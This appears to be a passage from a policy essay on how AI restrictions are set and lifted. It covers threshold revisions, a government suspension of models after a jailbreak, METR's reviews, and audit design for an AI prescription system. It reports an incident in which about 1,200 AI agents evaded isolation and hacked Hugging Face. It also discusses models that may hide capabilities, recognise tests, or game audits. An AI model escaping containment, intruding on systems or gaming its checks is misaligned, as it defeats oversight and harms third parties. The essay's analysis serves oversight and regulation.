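The ambiguity argument supports a different conclusion from the one Anthropic drew. If nobody can tell whether a model has crossed a threshold, the developer could treat it as having crossed until the evidence shows otherwise. Anthropic did this in May 2025, at a cost that was reasonable by its own account. It gave up on doing the same at higher levels because the safeguards there are much more expensive or don't exist.

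### Thresholds that move

The new policy has changed often. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, lists four revisions between April and July 2026. Some changes were to the thresholds. Before February, one threshold for AI that does AI research was a model that could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic. The February version dropped it and kept a higher one, a model that could compress two years of progress at the 2018 to 2024 pace into one year. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from August, has sections on a further update to that threshold and an update to the one for novel biological and chemical weapons.

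There are good reasons to revise a threshold that turns out to be badly drawn, as NIH did with the rules on recombinant DNA. But NIH eventually had to publish each proposed change 30 days ahead and discuss it in public. It is hard to hold a company to a threshold, or to the consequences of crossing it, if the company can change both.

Anthropic's promise to keep its protections against biological and chemical weapons, whatever its rivals do, also depends on its own vigilance. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic disclosed in the August report that the filters had been off for eleven months in exchanges with contractors. The public learned of this from Anthropic, which is a point in favour of the risk reports, but an outside inspector might have found it sooner.

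### Google's and OpenAI's promises

Google's best-known restriction was unconditional. In 2018, after employees protested against its work on a Pentagon drone project, Google published principles that listed uses it would not pursue, including weapons and surveillance that violated international norms. It removed the list in February 2025. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior vice president, explained in a blog post that there was a global competition for leadership in AI and that democracies should lead it. Google signed a Pentagon agreement five months later. The pledge was based on principle, so better technology was not a reason to end it. But because it was a company's own statement of principles, nobody outside Google had the power to keep it in force.

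OpenAI built an exception into its promise. In April 2025 it updated its Preparedness Framework, which works much like Anthropic's policy, to say it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first confirm that the overall risk had really changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

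A clause like this is reasonable for one company, but it weakens the whole group's safeguards when several adopt it. The least careful developer can then set off a chain of relaxations in which each company correctly blames another. The company that wants to relax its rules also judges whether its rival's safeguards are comparable, usually without being able to see them.

### When a model is safe because it is weak

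Under the new policy, Anthropic's main public evidence of safety is its risk report. The company's rating on misalignment was worse in the August report, which covered models up to 15 July 2026, than in the February one. Misalignment means that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. Anthropic still judged the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment to be low.

METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, reviewed that judgment in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed as a best guess that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards or its training of the models' behaviour. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its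 methods would have detected a higher risk. Passages that Anthropic left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than outsiders would assume.

A simple model shows why limited capability is a poor basis for lasting assurance. Let *a* be the chance that a model has harmful aims, *c* the chance that it could cause a catastrophe if it tried and nobody intervened, and *s* the chance that the safeguards then fail to stop it. The risk is

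*a* × *c* × *s*

Suppose, with invented figures, that *a* is 20%, *s* is 50% and *c* is one in 1,000. The risk is 0.2 × 0.001 × 0.5, or one in 10,000. If the next model has the same aims and safeguards but a 50% chance of succeeding, the risk is 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.5, or one in 20. It would probably be even higher, because a more capable model is also better at getting past safeguards.

Evidence about a model's aims, or about how well the monitoring works, can carry over at least partly to its successor, but evidence that the model is too weak to do much harm can't, because the successor is stronger by design. Amodei expected his objection to AI weapons to lose force as the models improved. When a use is allowed because the model is too weak to do much harm, improvement instead weakens the reason for allowing it.

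The structure of Anthropic's report fits METR's reading. Its first supporting claim is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. The limitations it lists include that the models may have more covert capability than Anthropic believes, that capabilities could change suddenly as models grow, and that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic thinks.

It is also unclear what better evidence would look like. Ajeya Cotra, who has investigated AI incidents for METR, wrote in September that researchers had no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system would try to undermine human control (Cotra 2026, *Evidence about risk should be transparent*). Companies publish scores on tests of good behaviour, but training may only have taught the models to do well on those tests. Cotra worried that people were discussing how to verify companies' safety claims before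 anyone had worked out how to make claims that could be proved false.

### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026 the US government imposed a restriction of its own. Anthropic had released two versions of one model on 9 June. Claude Mythos 5, which could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people, went only to trusted organisations that defend computer systems. Claude Fable 5 went to the public with classifiers that intercepted risky requests and passed them to a weaker model.

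On 12 June, Anthropic received an export-control directive to cut off all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The directive covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality immediately, so it switched both models off for everyone. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, called the directive an escalation in the use of export controls on AI.

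The letter did not explain the security concern in detail. The government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had got past Fable's safeguards by prompting it to identify software flaws. In one case Fable also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw.

Anthropic complied and objected the same day. In Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company made several arguments:

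- The method was narrow. Government agencies, Britain's AI Security Institute and private testers had spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards before the launch, and none had found a universal jailbreak, a trick that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities.
- The flaws were minor and already known, and other public models could find them without any trick.
- No developer can make a model perfectly resistant to jailbreaks. A government that withdrew models for every narrow one would stop nearly all new releases.
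- The government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a legal process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

Anthropic later tested the second argument. Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same flaws, and every model Anthropic tried, including its small Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit.

Anthropic considered the bypass minor because of how its classifiers work. They block dangerous requests, ambiguous ones and, as a safety margin, many that are probably harmless. Anthropic made this margin wider for Fable than ever before. A user who gets past the classifier may therefore obtain only something from the margin, such as routine help with fixing code. Anthropic says this is what the Amazon researchers did. The government never published its own view, so nobody outside can compare the two.

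Over the next two weeks Anthropic trained a new classifier to block the reported behaviour. On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore access to Mythos for more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned worldwide on 1 July. Bove (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that Anthropic had earlier resisted requests to take Fable off the market voluntarily.

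### Who judged the fix?

Anthropic wrote in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that the new classifier blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, and that the remaining answers were not detailed enough to help an attacker. Researchers from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing institute, tried the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which issued the directive and later lifted it.

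CAISI, a body outside the company, did check the fix, while Axon had no such check for its body cameras. But the public knows CAISI's verdict only from Anthropic's description. The department never said what block rate it required, or whether block rate was its criterion. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, wrote that officials had worked with the company to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests, which no laboratory can test.

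Anthropic did not say how many attempts its 99% figure is based on. Showing a block rate above 99% with 95% confidence takes about 300 attempts without a miss. Even if only one attempt in 100 got through, an attacker who tried 100 times would have a 63% chance of at least one success, assuming the attempts were independent. The figure also covers only the technique in the report, and attackers can invent others.

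If the old safeguards were already extraordinarily strong and weaker models could do the same things, the new classifier added little security. It also blocks harmless coding requests more often. The government may have had a better reason that it kept secret. If it didn't, it seems to have imposed the restriction without a clear standard of comparison, and the restriction ended when the company did something visible.

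Anthropic has since proposed making such judgments more consistent with a common scale, which it is drafting with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. The scale scores a jailbreak on four questions: how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort it takes to use, and how easily others could find it. The Amazon finding would score low on the first. With an agreed scale, officials could say in advance how severe a jailbreak must be before they act. But the companies drafting it all develop AI models, and each would gain from a lenient scale.

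### What the testing institutes can do

| Checker | How it gets access | Can it stop a release? |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI, United States | Voluntary agreements with companies | No, though its parent department used export controls |
| AI Security Institute, Britain | Voluntary agreements with companies | No |
| AI Office, European Union | Legal power to demand documents and evaluate models | Yes, in the EU |
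| METR, nonprofit | Agreements with companies, which may redact its findings | No |

In *The Law of Stop*, Perez (2026) traces the American arrangement to agreements that Anthropic and OpenAI signed in August 2024 with CAISI's predecessor. By May 2026 Microsoft, Google and xAI had joined. On 2 June, ten days before the directive, President Trump signed an order on advanced AI that stated it did not authorize compulsory licensing or approval of new models before release. The government therefore used export law against Anthropic. It relied on the voluntary agreements when it asked OpenAI to delay GPT-5.6 that month. OpenAI complied under protest and released the model in July.

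Voluntary testing has produced useful work, and companies may share more with an institute that cannot punish them. But a company can stop participating when the results are inconvenient. By contrast, the government's new rules on gain-of-function research back the review body with the threat of lost funding.

The European AI Office has the clearest legal powers. Since August 2026 the European Commission, acting through the office, has been able to fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover and order it to restrict a general-purpose model or withdraw it from the EU market. It isn't yet clear how quickly the office could use these powers if a model proved dangerous days after its release.

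Oren Perez, a law professor at Bar-Ilan University in Israel, surveyed 40 AI laws, standards and similar documents from the United States, Europe, China, South Korea and Vietnam. Only seven contained binding requirements about stopping an AI system, and none fully set out when a stopped system may start again. He thinks current rules almost entirely neglect staged returns like Fable's, with evidence required along the way.

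Anthropic's position on stronger powers is unclear. In June it wanted a law letting the government block unsafe releases. In October critics attacked a leaked draft bill that the company had shared with Congress. Calvin said the bill would override parts of state law and set an enormously high bar for federal officials to block a model. Amodei agreed that the company could have handled the matter better.

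### Evaluators inside the company

An institute that tests only finished products before release would have been too late to prevent an accident at OpenAI in July 2026. The company was testing its models' hacking skills internally with reduced safeguards. About 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, found a way to communicate and reached the open internet. Some 700 of them broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion without knowing who was behind it, and OpenAI took four days to trace it to its own agents.

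Days after OpenAI disclosed the breach, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies called for an international ability to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". In an essay on 12 September, Amodei proposed that independent evaluators work inside the companies and that developers coordinate capability checkpoints, agreed stages at which they would check their models before going further. The heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the essay the same day, and Sam Altman committed OpenAI to the evaluator proposal.

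Work on outside evaluators has progressed more visibly than work on checkpoints. Companies including Anthropic signed a White House accord pledging to work with outside auditors or evaluators. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) announced that the company had begun to give a METR team access much like an employee's. It was also working with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and the consultancy Accenture. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six METR employees have company equipment and office space, and that Anthropic can still require them to redact some sensitive findings.

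This improves on METR's October review, which relied only on Anthropic's internal report and which the company could have vetoed, though it removed nothing. But once METR had more access, a smaller share of its evidence became public. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, METR could state its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The company said it wanted to withhold information that could help other developers go faster. That is a sensible reason, perhaps even a safety reason, but readers still have to trust METR's judgment, and METR itself found that much of the hidden evidence could support more than one interpretation.

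METR has been willing to disagree with Anthropic. METR (2026) concluded in May that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its claim that the risk from models automating research was very low. In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk from the July models was low but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

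Under the 2023 version of the policy, such a finding could have led to a dispute about whether Anthropic had to pause. Williams and Freund say that under the February 2026 version, the company would only have to pursue the relevant goals in its own published plan if a model reached the threshold for automated research. METR can tell the public that it thinks a model has crossed a threshold, but it cannot make Anthropic stop.

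The checkpoints are meant to supply some of that force, because companies that slowed down together would not lose ground to one another. The four companies don't appear to have agreed on which abilities a checkpoint would measure, who would measure them, or what a company would have to do if it failed. Slowing down has proved possible, though. By late September both OpenAI and Anthropic had reported slowing some of their trial-and-reward training to improve safety after a series of incidents. Each company made that decision on its own and can reverse it on its own.

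## How can a restriction be written to end at the right time?

None of the AI rules that Perez surveyed fully sets out when a stopped system may run again. Only three have binding provisions for halting a system that is already running: the EU's AI Act, a South Korean law and Vietnam's 2025 law on AI. Vietnam's is the most complete. After a serious incident, developers must fix, suspend or recall the system and notify the authorities, who can also order a suspension. But the law sets no test that the system must pass before it restarts, and names nobody to certify the result.

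Perez recommends that officials who order an emergency stop give their reasons, renew the order regularly or let it expire, and name both the conditions for restarting and the person who certifies that they have been met. Whoever writes a longer restriction must similarly decide whether it ends on a date or when a condition is met, what happens if nobody acts, who must prove what, who pays for the evidence, and what would bring the restriction back.

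### Dates, conditions and defaults

A restriction that ends on a set date is easy to apply, but the date has no connection with whether the technology works. The restriction can instead end when a condition related to the technology's performance is met, but someone has to judge whether it has been, and the condition can go unmet for decades, as California's condition on nuclear waste has.

It also matters whether a restriction ends or continues when lawmakers do nothing. Gersen (2007), in *Temporary Legislation*, argued that this is the only difference between temporary and permanent laws, and that it is a large one because passing a law takes so much effort. In 2004 the US Congress let a ten-year ban on certain assault weapons lapse, although some members had proposed making it permanent. Because the ban expired automatically, its opponents didn't need a majority to repeal it.

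An expiry date on a ban has the opposite effect to an expiry date on a permission. When California's ban on facial recognition in police body cameras expired, officers were free to use it, whereas when Virginia's permission for local police expired, a near-ban returned.

Lawmakers may barely study the evidence when a law is due to expire, though supporters of expiry dates hope they will. *Sunset Clauses and Post-Legislative Scrutiny* (Molloy, Mousmouti and De Vrieze, 2022) gives several examples. Sixteen sections of the Patriot Act, the US security law of 2001, were due to expire in 2005, but Congress renewed the law several times after very limited evaluation. In Britain, 13 members of Parliament attended the first debate on renewing a 2005 law that let ministers restrict terrorism suspects. A committee later spent 32 minutes considering whether to keep that law's replacement for another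 five years. Molloy and colleagues also cite an international study by John Finn, who found that anti-terrorism laws very rarely expire.

Bar-Siman-Tov (2017) reported in *New Study Explores Relationship Between Temporary (Sunset) Legislation, Better Regulation, and Experimentalist* that most of the temporary laws he studied in Israel's parliament had expired. Anti-terrorism laws may be less likely to expire, because few politicians want the blame for ending one shortly before an attack.

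Some of Israel's temporary rules have lasted, though. Kotler Hadari (2020), in *The political turmoil*, described a provision that lets security guards take their guns home, which ministers had repeatedly extended over five years. A campaigner against it said nobody had collected data on its effects. Bar-Siman-Tov told her that some members of parliament had said they would support a particular law only if it were temporary, so an expiry date can help a weak rule pass. Bar-Siman-Tov wants every temporary law to require that its effects be measured and reported, because members sometimes receive the data as late as the morning of the debate.

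In *The Economic Effects of Sunset Laws*, Quandt summarises a study he wrote with T. Jones on expiry dates in American states. It found that they work best when lawmakers believe the rule will lapse and must actively choose to renew it. The study covered 1963 to 2022, according to *New Research*, published by the Cicero Institute, the think tank where Quandt works. Many of these expiry dates were meant to produce leaner government, so their success is weak evidence about safety rules, whose lapse could hurt people. Molloy and colleagues cite a 1990 survey in which 12 states had given up their sunset reviews, partly because of the expense and the lobbying.

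For a dangerous use, it seems safest to keep the ban until someone shows that the exit criterion has been met, and to let any permission lapse unless officials renew it. Officials would have to rule on the evidence by a set date and publish their reasons, because otherwise they could keep the ban forever by ignoring applications.

An expiry date on a permission helps only if the harm stops when the permission ends. Bar-Siman-Tov imagines a two-month law for cutting off thieves' hands, which would do permanent damage. A one-year permission to create gene-edited babies would have the same problem.

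### Who has to prove what, and who pays?

When evidence is scarce, the outcome often depends on who has the burden of proof. Suppose auditors check 10,000 decisions made by a company's medical program and find one serious error. At 95% confidence, the company can't rule out a true error rate as high as one in 2,100, and the regulator can't rule out one as low as one in 195,000. If the rule requires fewer than one error in 10,000 decisions, neither side can prove its case, so whichever side has the burden loses. Putting the burden on the company delays a good product, but putting it on the regulator exposes patients to a bad one while officials collect evidence.

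The comparison standard can be fixed or can move with human performance. A fixed standard lets a company plan, but it goes out of date as doctors improve. A moving standard stays current, but a company could fail to meet it without its product getting any worse, and someone would have to keep auditing the doctors. A reasonable compromise is to fix the standard for a few years and reset it at each review.

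Checking enough cases to measure rare errors is expensive. Doctronic, the company in Utah's first prescribing pilot, charges $39 for a video visit. If checking one renewal cost the same, 30,000 checks would cost about $1.2 million, while the renewals would bring in $120,000 at $4 each. Small firms might not be able to afford the audit, and a firm that hires its own auditor can choose a lenient one. If the state pays instead, lawmakers can keep a ban in place by cutting the audit budget. Another option is for the company to pay a fee to the regulator, which would choose the auditor.

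### What brings the limit back?

A permission also needs a way to end early. Perez studied 1,213 reported incidents of harm from AI and found that nothing stopped the system in about 80% of them. In 632 incidents, the system could in principle have been stopped, but something needed to stop it was missing. The missing element was legal authority in 506 of these, although this figure depends partly on his decision to classify harm from deepfakes on online platforms as a legal problem. For physical harm and AI agents, it was usually a technical way to stop the system. A drafter therefore has to give someone the power to stop the system and require the company to maintain a working way to do it.

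Whoever decides whether to stop using a system should also be able to find out what is happening. Under the EU's AI Act, a hospital must suspend a high-risk system if it has reason to think the system could be dangerous even when used as instructed. Perez points out that the provider writes those instructions and that the hospital gets no independent way to discover the danger.

Barnett and Scher propose an "Off Switch", the technical, legal and institutional means to halt advanced AI development worldwide. Governments would build it before deciding whether to use it.

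### Two exit conditions for AI

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds people at almost all mental tasks. The statement said the ban should last until there was broad scientific consensus that the work would be done safely and controllably, and strong public support for it. Like the 2015 formula for gene-edited babies, the proposal combines a safety condition with a social one.

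It would be hard to declare these conditions met. The statement did not specify who would count the scientists or how many dissenters would break the consensus. Researchers employed by AI companies might count in one survey and not in another. Measured public support would depend on the wording of the poll. The scientists would also have to agree about a system that nobody had built, using evidence from weaker ones.

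That may suit the signatories. A short public statement has to attract people who would disagree about the details, and a very high bar makes sense when nobody could undo a mistake. If governments adopted such a ban, its vagueness would tend to keep it in place. But a government that wanted to go ahead could appoint a friendly panel and announce a consensus, and critics would have no agreed measure with which to challenge it.

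A narrow numerical test has the opposite weakness, because a product can pass it without being reliable in use. Virginia required police face-matching software to find 98% of true matches, which was easy to check, but a company could meet the requirement on photographs unlike the ones detectives use. Developers can also submit versions until one passes by luck. If a test has 95% confidence, a product exactly at the limit has a 5% chance of passing, so a company that submits 14 such versions has about a 51% chance that at least one passes. Some developers may also cheat, as Volkswagen did when it programmed its diesel cars to pass emissions tests.

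### A clause for heart medicines

Suppose a company has invented Larkspur, an AI system that renews prescriptions for heart medicines, and a state wants to let it work without a doctor once it is safe enough. A first draft of the restriction might look like this.

| Part | Draft wording |
|---|---|
| Restriction | No pharmacy may fill a heart-medicine renewal from Larkspur unless a doctor has approved it. |
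| Exit criterion | The restriction ends when the company shows, with 95% confidence, that Larkspur makes fewer than one serious error in 10,000 renewals. |
| Auditor | An independent auditor checks the renewals. |
| Updates | The company repeats the audit after any major update. |
| Review | The health department reviews the permission after three years. |
| Withdrawal | The department may withdraw permission if Larkspur proves unsafe. |

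By the zero-failure rule, the company needs about 30,000 audited renewals without a serious error. A plan that allows one error needs about 47,000 renewals, and a plan that allows two needs about 63,000. The state has to choose a plan before the audit starts, and the choice affects how often a good program passes.

| True rate of serious errors | Chance of passing with 30,000 cases and no errors | Chance of passing with 63,000 cases and up to two errors |
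|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 5% | 5% |
| 1 in 30,000 | 37% | 65% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 74% | 97% |

Both plans are equally strict with a program at the limit, but the longer one is much fairer to a good program. It also takes more time. If Larkspur handles 100 renewals a day, 30,000 cases take about 10 months and 63,000 take about 21. Patients can be safe meanwhile, because a doctor still decides every renewal and Larkspur's decision is only recorded. The state chooses the longer plan.

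### How the company could get round it

The draft doesn't define "serious error", so the company could count only deaths. The state should define it as a renewal that a careful doctor would expect to put the patient at risk of death, hospital treatment or lasting injury, whether or not the harm happened. One doctor checks each case, and a panel of three decides the doubtful ones. Doctors miss some errors, so the auditor should add known bad renewals to the cases to measure how many they miss. If the doctors catch only 80% of them, the company needs about 79,000 cases instead of 63,000.

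Larkspur could also pass the audit with too high an error rate on one drug. Suppose it makes serious errors only with a drug that accounts for 2% of renewals, and does so once in 1,000 times. Its overall rate would be one in 50,000, and it would have about an 87% chance of passing, although patients on that drug would face ten times the permitted risk. The state could require a separate audit for each high-risk drug. But at two renewals a day, 63,000 cases would take about 86 years, so in practice doctors would keep control of that drug's renewals.

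Larkspur could pass the audit by sending every difficult patient to a doctor, which is good behaviour that the state should allow. But if it referred 30% of patients during the audit and only 10% later, it would be deciding kinds of cases it had not been tested on. The permission should hold only while the share of patients referred stays close to the share in the audit.

The company could also stop the audit when the results happen to look good. If it could claim success after 30,000 cases without an error, or otherwise continue to 63,000, a program with an error rate exactly at the limit would have about an 8% chance of passing instead of 5%. The company should therefore register the audit plan with the department beforehand, and the auditor should publish failures. After a failed audit, the next one should require 99% confidence, which means about 84,000 cases with no more than two errors.

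Requiring an "independent" auditor doesn't prevent the company from choosing and paying that auditor. The company should instead pay the department, which picks an auditor who has done no recent work for the company and gives them direct access to the records. The auditor should draw cases at random from real requests, so that Larkspur can't behave differently when it detects a test.

The update rule lets the company decide which changes count as major. Restarting the count after every change would freeze the software for 21 months and discourage the company from fixing faults. The auditor could instead run each new version on the stored requests and have doctors check only the decisions that changed, about 1,260 cases if 2% changed. The company must never see the stored requests. A version that asks patients different questions would still need new live cases, because the old answers won't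 fit. A change that only makes Larkspur refuse more often could go live immediately, if doctors are available to see the refused patients.

Larkspur may also run on another company's AI model, which that company could change without notice. Perez found a similar gap in the EU's AI Act. A firm that substantially modifies a high-risk system takes over most of the legal duties for it, even if the original developer still runs the model and is better able to stop it. The state should require a contract that obliges the supplier to keep the audited version unchanged and to cut off access to it when the department orders.

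If the rule says only that "the department reviews the permission", a debate as short as the British one could satisfy it. The state should name a calendar date on which the permission ends unless the department publishes a decision based on new audit results. A Canadian anti-terrorism law set its expiry at the end of Parliament's fifteenth sitting day after 31 December 2006, which Molloy and colleagues criticise as needlessly hard to work out. The department should also reset the limit of one in 10,000 if doctors have become safer.

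The withdrawal rule lets officials wait as long as they like. After approval, the auditor should keep checking a random 100 renewals a day, and three serious errors in a block of 10,000 checks should end the permission. The company would then need a new audit. A program with a true rate of one error in 30,000 would lose its permission by chance in about one block in 200. If the rate rose to one in 1,000, the auditor would probably find the third error within about a month. A single suspicious death should allow the department to suspend Larkspur for 30 days. The suspension would then end unless the department gave reasons for extending it, as Perez recommends.

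Stopping the software can hurt people too, because suddenly coming off some heart drugs is dangerous. Perez argues that hospitals and other essential services should have to maintain a minimum level of service when AI is interrupted. In this case, pharmacists could supply 30 days of medicine while doctors took over.

### Does an exact test invite early approval?

Critics of exact criteria can argue that a company that has spent more than $2 million on an audit and passed will say it has earned approval, and that officials will then find it hard to refuse, even if they notice a danger the test doesn't measure. Larkspur's audit, for example, counts bad renewals but not patients who miss the diagnosis of a new illness because they stopped seeing a doctor. Somebody also had to choose the figure of one in 10,000 before anyone knew how the software would fail.

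A vague criterion leaves the decision to whoever is in power when the question comes up. The majority on the International Whaling Commission could keep its moratorium after accepting the science, the Pentagon decides what "appropriate" human judgment means, and Anthropic could call its own thresholds ambiguous and withdraw its promise to pause. Any of them may have been right, but outsiders had little to test their decisions against. By contrast, someone who disputes Larkspur's approval can point to a particular renewal and say the auditor misjudged it.

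The better response to the critics is to treat the number as a minimum. Officials could still refuse approval for reasons listed in advance, such as a serious harm the audit didn't measure, evidence of cheating, or too few doctors to take over if the software fails. They would have to publish the reason within, say, 90 days of the auditor's report. A hostile department could abuse this power, but a company can challenge a published reason in court more easily than a general feeling that the time isn't right.

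This approach suits decisions that are frequent, easy to count and mostly reversible. Nobody can run 63,000 trials of a superintelligent AI to see how many end in disaster. A ban on developing one would have to depend on people's judgment, so its text could be exact only about who judges, what evidence they must see and how large a majority they need.
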